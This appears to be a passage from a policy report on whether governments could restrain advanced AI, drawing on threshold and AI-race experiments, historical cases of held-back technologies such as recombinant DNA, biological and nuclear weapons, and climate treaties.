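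The reason is how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. With a known threshold of 150 and 149 chips bought, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return on every chip. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. Everyone would like the others to buy more chips, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

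When the threshold was uncertain, the students contributed much less than they had pledged. Groups with an unknown threshold and a known loss proposed about 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and contributed 77. About four in five players gave less than they had pledged when the threshold was unknown, whereas 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged when it was known.

The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty people can stand. If the possible range is *w* chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/*w* + €0.05 to its buyer, which covers the €1 cost only if *w* is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges and 500 students, again in groups of ten:

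| Possible threshold (chips) | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicted. (The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups.)

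Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, and estimates vary enormously. If these experiments are a guide, this uncertainty is a greater obstacle to restraint than doubt about how bad the loss would be. Campaigners who persuade governments that superintelligence could be catastrophic may therefore win declarations but little action, unless someone can also say roughly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries can get around this problem by punishing one another for crossing a line they have drawn themselves, as they do with trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A compute cap could serve as such a line, since the penalty would deter countries from crossing it even if the real danger began elsewhere.

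In the games, generous players could make up for a stingy one by buying more chips, but in an AI race, restraint by other countries cannot make up for one country building a superintelligence.

### Experiments framed as AI races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 340 people completed a game that simulated an AI race between two rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and bonuses for the whole session could reach £5.

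The winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players facing 10 per cent took somewhat more risks, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

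A later analysis of the data showed that players copied each other. If a rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This fits the assurance game well, since players seemed to care less about the danger than about what their rival was doing.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest model, players who were behind took more risks if both sides had just played safe, but the result was barely statistically significant. It was no longer significant without each player's first choice, and the simplest versions of the model reversed its sign. These results cannot show whether people would stop racing, because the players had no option to stop. The winner's accident also did not harm the loser, so the players lacked the shared danger that gives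 rivals a common interest.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most of the models used only a few of the common patterns of play, whereas people used all of them. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, for which about half of the games fitted no common pattern.

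Pham and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about running thousands of simulated races this way instead of paying people to take part. They tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. It played differently when they gave it the correct arithmetic. Stronger models may understand the game better, but a plausible sequence of moves doesn't prove that they do, and it isn't evidence of what a government would do.

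### Students and states

A student in Magdeburg stood to lose €15 by gambling on what the others would do, whereas a government that gambles on its rivals could lose its country. Governments also have spies, diplomats, sanctions and years in which to respond. Higher stakes might make a government more careful, or more afraid of being left behind. Researchers cannot settle which in a laboratory, because they cannot put a country's survival at stake.

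Governments also act for other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a version of Milinski's game in which some players decided for others who watched. In the first game, 60 per cent of groups reached the target when six people played for themselves, but only 33 per cent did when six randomly chosen representatives played. The representatives also gave significantly less, perhaps because they felt they should compete for their side. The evidence is modest, since there were only 15 groups of each kind and later games showed no clear difference, but it suggests that people may cooperate more when they play for themselves than when they represent others.

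The experiments are most useful for comparisons within a single game, where the same kind of people play for the same money and only one rule changes. Barrett and Dannenberg's result is convincing because it comes from such a comparison. Making the threshold uncertain took groups from near-certain success to complete failure, and the change occurred close to where the theory predicted. States face the same problem whenever each bears the full burden of its own restraint but receives only a small part of the benefit. Unlike the students, states can change the rules, for instance by agreeing on penalties before anyone is tempted to break a promise.

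## Technologies that were held back, and technologies that were not

Historians can test the claim that if somebody is able to build a technology and would gain a lot from it, somebody builds it within a few decades. They can do this by studying what governments and scientists did when a valuable technology came within reach. The slogan "if it can be built, it will be" is impossible to refute because it sets no date, and somebody may yet build whatever people have refused to build so far.

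### Two collections of cases

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. A company that drops a new aeroplane because it would lose money doesn't count. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading.

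Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the group. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up in each, along with 11 further candidates that nobody has yet investigated, from airships to fracking:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
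- Nuclear power, in the countries that restricted it, would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how climate scientists and campaigners blocked geoengineering experiments, Italy banned nuclear power, and ethics boards discouraged human challenge trials. Regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving something that goes wrong than for refusing something that would have gone well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Builders who complete few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive. Geoengineering remains untested because opponents blocked the experiments,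 and they can then cite the lack of testing as a reason to oppose it.

Most of the gains would have gone to the public, which weakens these cases as evidence. A drug company could not have collected the value of ending a pandemic a month early. AI Impacts considers this the main reason for doubt, and cannot say whether the real incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The cases are good evidence that people forgo benefits to society, but weaker evidence that they forgo personal wealth.

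The legal scholar Matthijs Maas covered a much wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the law site Verfassungsblog. He has also described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further analysis. They include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. Fear of the technology explains only some of the cases. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Some explanations are doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers found petrol more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it just as well.

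Neither collection can show how often people resist, because both come from searches for resistance. If Maas's 160 cases came from 200 temptations, people resisted 80 per cent of the time, but if they came from 16,000, people resisted only 1 per cent of the time. Maas argues that there are probably more cases than anyone has counted, since a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. That is plausible, but nobody has counted the temptations that people gave in to either. Mechanize's list of simultaneous inventions has the opposite bias, since it includes only technologies that people did invent. The individual cases are more useful than the totals, because they show what made people stop and what made them start again.

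### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague worried that bacteria might pick up tumour genes and infect laboratory workers, so Berg put off further experiments. On 26 July 1974 Berg and others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, these were giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.

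Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the highest level. Some also needed bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. No law required any of this, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies complied voluntarily. The dangers turned out to be small, and the NIH later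 relaxed many of the rules.

The scientists knew that they were delaying something valuable. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that the technique would revolutionise molecular biology, and Stanford University filed for a patent on it in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at which Francis Black of Yale argued that researchers trying to control cancer ought to accept some risk. But the pause delayed each laboratory by only seven months, and rival laboratories paused too.

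Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, attributed Asilomar's success to the researchers having raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before an entrenched opposition formed. He doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, in which people had money at stake or disagreed about basic values.

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal, though Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced any evidence, and nobody has confirmed one in the thirty years since Dolly.

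Restraint on editing the genes of babies failed much sooner. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* noted that events were closely following those of the 1970s, from informal discussions to a published call for a ban and then a conference. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists had almost unanimously condemned such experiments, but He worked in secret and needed only a small team and some willing parents. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

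The most recent case is mirror life. Many biological molecules can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, because they detect microbes partly by molecular shape. They also warned that the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect it. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the 38, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell.

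The scientists who called for restraint on mirror bacteria acted at a much earlier stage than Berg had. They thought nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, so no company depends on one yet. They also left researchers free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. This should make restraint fairly easy, but two years of it are weak evidence that restraint works, since nobody could have built the organism anyway.

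### States that promised to stop

The United States gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969, a decision Joy later cited as a precedent for relinquishment. Britain then proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of inspections from the British draft. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

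The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, while the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention was being drafted. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the expanded programme as by far the largest of its kind in history. It had 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

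Fear of the United States was only part of the reason. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that scientists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Even after 1969, US agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the American programme was continuing in secret. This seems a very poor strategy in an assurance game, where each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same, although Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it had no effect on the Soviet decision.

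The Soviet programme stayed secret for years despite a serious accident. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth about the accident only 13 years after it happened, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

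Governments still accuse one another of cheating. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article from Georgetown University, reports that in 2021 the United States first explicitly accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports a similar American assessment of North Korea. The convention still has no inspectors, and in August 2026 its members were negotiating over verification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*. Yet Imperiale and Casadevall point out that the convention has 188 members and that there is no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The convention may be part of the reason, although fear of retaliation could also explain it.

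Nuclear weapons had inspectors and offered countries a much bigger advantage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the Americans would then give up their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this episode that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals thinkable, but that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

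Later efforts to limit nuclear weapons were less ambitious and more successful. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have them in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine did. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. The reasons for this restraint included the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspections, export controls, and American promises to defend allies that had no nuclear weapons. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. North Korea nevertheless left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which shows that a poor and isolated state can build one if it is determined enough.

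### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the most famous example of a country abandoning a powerful weapon, and Dafoe uses it to show what happens to those who abstain. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them on a large scale. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, concentrated gunsmiths in a few places, required a licence for each order and let production dwindle. Perrin thought the samurai's attachment to the sword was a major reason.

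Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. Conrad Totman argued in a review that demand for guns fell because the wars had ended. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect crops from boar and deer, and regional lords kept arsenals and gunnery schools. The shoguns controlled gun production but did not impose the 250-year ban on firearms that Maas lists. With little fighting and no foreign invader, nobody had much reason to improve the weapons. The case is better evidence for Dafoe's claim that competition drives technology than for Perrin's hope that a society can renounce a weapon it needs.

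### The conditions for restraint

The table compares the cases and adds advanced AI. Many entries are judgements, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of one condition from another.

| | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Cloned or edited babies | Nuclear weapons | Guns in Japan | Mirror life | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to a defector** | A few months' lead | Moderate | Fame, a small market | Very high | Low in peacetime | Low so far | Very high |
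| **Visibility** | Low until publication | Low | Low until birth | High | Fairly high | Low | High for large sites, low for their use |
| **Capable actors** | Dozens of laboratories | Many states | Many laboratories | Dozens of states | Licensed gunsmiths | None yet | A few companies |
| **Substitutes** | Safer strains | Nuclear weapons | Ordinary IVF | Protection by an ally | Existing guns, swords | Mirror molecules | Narrower AI, in part |
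| **Who enforced restraint** | Scientists, then funders | Nobody | Courts and scientists | Inspectors and great powers | The shogun | Scientists and funders | No international body |
| **How long it held** | Seven months, then rules | Broken from the start | Cloning 30 years, editing 3 | Partly, for 80 years | Partly, for 200 years | Two years, untested | Not yet tried |

Of the technologies in the table, nuclear weapons are the closest to AI in value. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. AI may be even harder to resist than the bomb, because companies can sell every improvement in AI, while a half-developed bomb is useless. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way.

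A large data centre is hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear reactor under construction is soon recognisable. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes to solve this by moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracking new chips from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that tracking is feasible largely because so few places can make the chips. It would therefore ban research into manufacturing methods that inspectors could not track.

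The small number of capable actors is currently the condition most favourable to restraint. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a few dozen advanced plants produce the chips on which progress relies. But more efficient algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model, would let more groups train such models. All three proposals would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms. This research needs little equipment beyond a computer, so policing it would be more like policing gene editing by scientists such as He Jiankui than inspecting a uranium plant.

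A finished model is also easier to copy than a bomb. One of RAND's four historical comparisons for AI is encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export, but the software spread over the internet anyway, and the government largely gave up in 2000. The same could happen with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to copy. This is why timing matters so much in *The Closing Window*. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors need to watch only large clusters, but once one exists, they have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

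Superintelligence has partial substitutes. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which would not combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, could provide most of what people want from AI in medicine and science. If so, a government could give up superintelligence without giving up new drugs, much as biologists can study mirror molecules without building a mirror bacterium. But Tool AI would not satisfy a general who fears that a rival will build something stronger.

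The nuclear comparison is least encouraging on enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union enforced limits on other countries while keeping their own nuclear weapons. With AI, the leading powers would have to restrain themselves and each other. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly continuing its weapons program after the United States had ended its own.

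Efforts to restrain AI may also have to meet a higher standard. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single superintelligence endangers everyone, even limiting it to nine states, the number that have nuclear weapons, would be a failure.

### Doubts about the successes

People may have given up only the technologies they did not much want. This is a fair description of human cloning, since couples who want children usually have other ways to have them, but it is less fair for biological weapons. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that Western governments wrongly came to believe that the American programme had failed to produce usable weapons. Maas thinks this mistake is common, and that people assume a technology would never have worked once a state has turned it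 down. The best evidence that biological weapons were worth having is how hard the Soviet Union worked to get them, but that also makes the treaty banning them look like a failure.

Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample to inevitability, because hardly anyone doubts their value and most states that considered acquiring them still went without. However, many of those states relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and no ally can offer protection from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

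Secret violations are a bigger problem for these lists, because researchers can count only the ones that came to light. Somebody compiling cases in 1988 might well have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA can also apply only to research that outsiders could see. Soviet leaders decided in about 1972 to build weapons with genetic engineering, and nobody in the West could have checked what their laboratories were doing in the autumn of 1974. A large secret AI project would be harder to hide than a biological one because of the equipment it needs, but discovering a violation after 17 years would be no use.

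Some successes may also turn out to be delays, because restraint that has lasted so far could still end. Thirty years have passed without a cloned baby, but that does not rule one out. The restraint on edited babies may be weakening, since an American company, Preventive, began work in 2025 on making embryo editing safe.

For many people who want to restrain AI, though, a delay would be enough. Berg's colleagues wanted time to find out how dangerous recombinant DNA was, and they got it. They never meant to abandon the technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly proposes a halt that governments could lift once they had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that limits on chips might be enough to delay dangerous AI by decades. If the aim is delay, slowing the spread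 of nuclear weapons for eighty years looks like a considerable achievement.

The usefulness of a delay depends on what people can learn during it. The biologists at Asilomar could agree on precautions after seven months because they already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, and they could tighten or loosen the rules as experiments went on. Nobody yet knows how to contain a superintelligence, so nobody can say whether learning how would take less than five years or more than fifty.

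## Global warming politics as a comparison

Global warming is the usual comparison for anyone asking whether governments could restrain a technology that is already in demand. Unlike most of the technologies that people have held back, fossil fuels were already part of daily life when governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, and governments have been trying to limit the damage from them ever since.

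The two problems have a similar structure. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so all countries share the danger, while the savings go to those that burn the fuel. Suppose that burning a tonne of coal saves a country $10 and does $100 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers 5 per cent of the damage gains a net $5, and everyone else loses $95. Large industries depend on the fuel, and most of the harm arrives decades after the profit. Nobody knows exactly where the worst dangers begin, either. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) warned of an elevated risk of irreversible changes, including the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet and of a major system of Atlantic currents, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026). Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with uncertain thresholds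 were about dangers of this kind.

### The record since 1990

In 2025, people emitted greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 54 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, a record, according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026). This total excludes changes in land use. EU Reporter, citing the same European Commission database, reports that emissions in 2024 were 65 per cent higher than in 1990. The 1990 total was therefore about 32.5 billion tonnes.

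The outlook has nevertheless improved. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that under current policies the world would be 2.7 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. The group's estimate was about 3.6 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. But almost all of the improvement came before 2021, and the group describes progress over the last five years as essentially stalled.

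UNEP's newest Emissions Gap Report, from October 2026, projects 2.8 °C under current policies and 2.6 °C if governments keep their pledges for the next decade, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). A gap of only 0.2 °C looks like good news, but it is small partly because many of the pledges are weak. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on course have typically promised less than current trends would deliver anyway. The report's executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the pledges with what is needed for a 66 per cent chance of limiting peak warming:

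| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pledges, if governments keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed for a peak of 1.9 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for a peak of 1.7–1.8 °C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

UNEP also concluded that it is too late to keep warming below 1.5 °C, even allowing for a brief excess of up to 0.1 °C. This is a point of no return in the sense defined earlier, since the scenarios behind this conclusion exclude emissions cuts that their designers considered infeasible. Governments had set the 1.5 °C limit themselves, much as they might set a compute cap for AI. Agreeing on a limit was not enough, because the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it.

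Further effort was still worthwhile after the target was missed. UNEP replaced it with the target in the last row of the table, which would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise the peak by about 0.1 °C, which is harmful but would not make later efforts pointless.

### Treaties and cheap solar panels

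Politics had some effect on emissions. The European Union's net emissions are 39 per cent below their 1990 level, although its economy has grown by 74 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026). Large polluters in the EU must buy allowances for what they emit. Emissions under this scheme fell by about 2 per cent in 2025, while those from transport, buildings, farming and waste, which it did not cover, hardly changed. That suggests the scheme works, though it is also easier to replace coal-fired power stations than to cut emissions from cattle.

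Cheaper clean energy has probably done more worldwide. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, with half of the avoided emissions in China. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from power generation fell by 0.9 per cent in 2025, even as total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by 0.7 per cent.

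It is hard to say how much of this is due to politics, because governments helped make clean energy cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which gave manufacturers a market before their panels could compete on price. Chinese factories then expanded, and panel prices fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s. A cheap substitute has an advantage over a treaty, because people keep buying it after a government changes policy. Solar panels are still cheap in the United States, for example, even though it left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

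No treaty has yet made global emissions fall for long. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) shows that past falls in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels coincided with crises: two oil shocks, the break-up of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The largest fall was 5.7 per cent, in 2020, when governments shut down much of the world economy. Emissions are likely to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because of a war that closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. To meet UNEP's most ambitious target, total greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by an average of 5.7 per cent a year for ten years.

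The climate record therefore offers little hope of halting AI but some hope of slowing it. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and by only 0.3 per cent a year in the decade after. People slowed the growth of something nearly every economy depends on, but it took them more than thirty years.

Baum, de Neufville and colleagues examined global warming, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and asteroid collisions in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (2019). They concluded that the extreme severity of a risk is often not enough to make people act on it, and the climate figures support this.

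### Carbon lock-in

In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), the economist Gregory Unruh explained why fossil fuels persist even when people know the harm and have alternatives. He argued that technologies and institutions grow up together and protect each other, in what he called a "techno-institutional complex". A coal-fired power station shows how this can happen:

1. **Infrastructure.** Once a company has built the station, a rival has to beat only its running costs. If a new coal station would cost $70 per megawatt-hour in all but an old one costs $30 to run, a solar farm at $50 will stop people building coal stations without closing any.
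2. **Networks.** Railways, mines and power lines connect to the station. Universities train engineers to run it, and banks learn how to lend to it.
3. **Jobs.** Miners, drivers and engineers earn their living from coal, and the town pays for its schools with the taxes.
4. **Votes.** Unions and trade associations organise these people, who vote for politicians who protect the industry.
5. **Policy.** The politicians grant subsidies or block taxes on carbon, which makes the next coal station a safer investment.

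Each round makes the next more likely, as in Hughes's account of technological momentum. Unruh did not think lock-in was permanent, but it means that voters can reject a policy even when it is cheap for society as a whole.

Some parts of this loop are weaker for AI. A coal station can run for forty years, but the chips in a data centre become outdated within several years. If companies stopped buying new ones, most of their hardware advantage would soon disappear. A finished data centre also employs few people for its cost, so AI has no equivalent of a mining town whose voters would defend the industry. However, the money committed to data centres gives investors and lenders a strong interest in continued growth, and millions of people who use AI at work could become as attached to it as drivers are to cars.

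### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. Five months before the protocol was adopted, the United States Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. One of the resolution's two sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal-mining state of West Virginia. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada joined, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew. The official penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, which a country could escape by leaving. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, some because their industries had collapsed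 with communism, but global emissions kept rising.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying substances the treaty controls. Because CFCs also trap heat, the treaty has limited global warming more than the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

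CFCs had only a few large producers. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments could control production without inspecting every refrigerator. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but it later supported an international agreement, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. This fits Baum and colleagues' general point that efforts to reduce a global risk can depend on the support of those who stand to lose from them. DuPont stood to lose much less than a coal company does under a climate treaty, because its customers would still buy refrigerants.

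The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out, because members agreed not to trade in CFCs with them. Suppose there are 100 countries, staying out saves each one $30 million a year, and each member's trade ban costs an outsider $1 million a year. With ten members, an outsider is still $20 million better off outside. With fifty, it is $20 million worse off, so it joins, which makes staying out costlier for the rest. Once more than thirty have joined, the rest gain by joining too, so the only difficulty is reaching that point. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries to give up CFCs.

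Members could also detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

### Where AI is easier to restrain

AI has few producers, as CFCs did, whereas almost every country burns coal, oil or gas. A few dozen plants make the advanced chips, and a handful of companies train the most capable models. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. A treaty on superintelligence could begin with two or three governments, and its members could penalise outsiders by refusing to sell them chips. This would work well against countries that import chips, but it would do little to the United States, or to China if it could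 make its own. The leading powers would therefore have to want the treaty first, as the United States wanted the Montreal Protocol.

The delay between profit and harm may also be much shorter for superintelligence than for global warming. A sixty-year-old minister who approves a coal mine will not be alive in 2100. If superintelligence arrives within a decade and goes badly, the people who allowed it will suffer along with everyone else.

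*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) argues that rich people can protect themselves from most environmental damage, for example by moving to higher ground, but could not protect themselves from machines that replace them as managers and investors. Restraining AI would therefore be in the interest of the people with the most power to block restrictions. This differs from climate politics, but it makes restraint more likely only if those people believe they could be replaced, and an investor who expects to own the winning machine will not believe that.

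### Where AI is harder

Clean energy succeeded because it gives people the same thing as coal. Solar electricity boils a kettle just as well, and a refrigerator without CFCs keeps milk just as cold. Superintelligence has no comparable substitute. Narrower AI systems might supply new medicines, as Aguirre argues, but they cannot provide the advantage over rivals that makes governments want to race. Unless somebody finds a kind of AI that is both safer and more useful to its owner, restraint will have to rely on rules, which have worked less well in climate policy than substitutes have.

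Speed is another difficulty, since even the Montreal Protocol was slow by the standards of AI. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, governments signed the treaty 13 years later, and rich countries ended production in 1996, 22 years after the warning. If Patel is right to expect superintelligence by 2030, governments have about four years to act. They would also lack an equivalent of the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 violations, because training a forbidden model leaves no trace that a foreign laboratory can collect.

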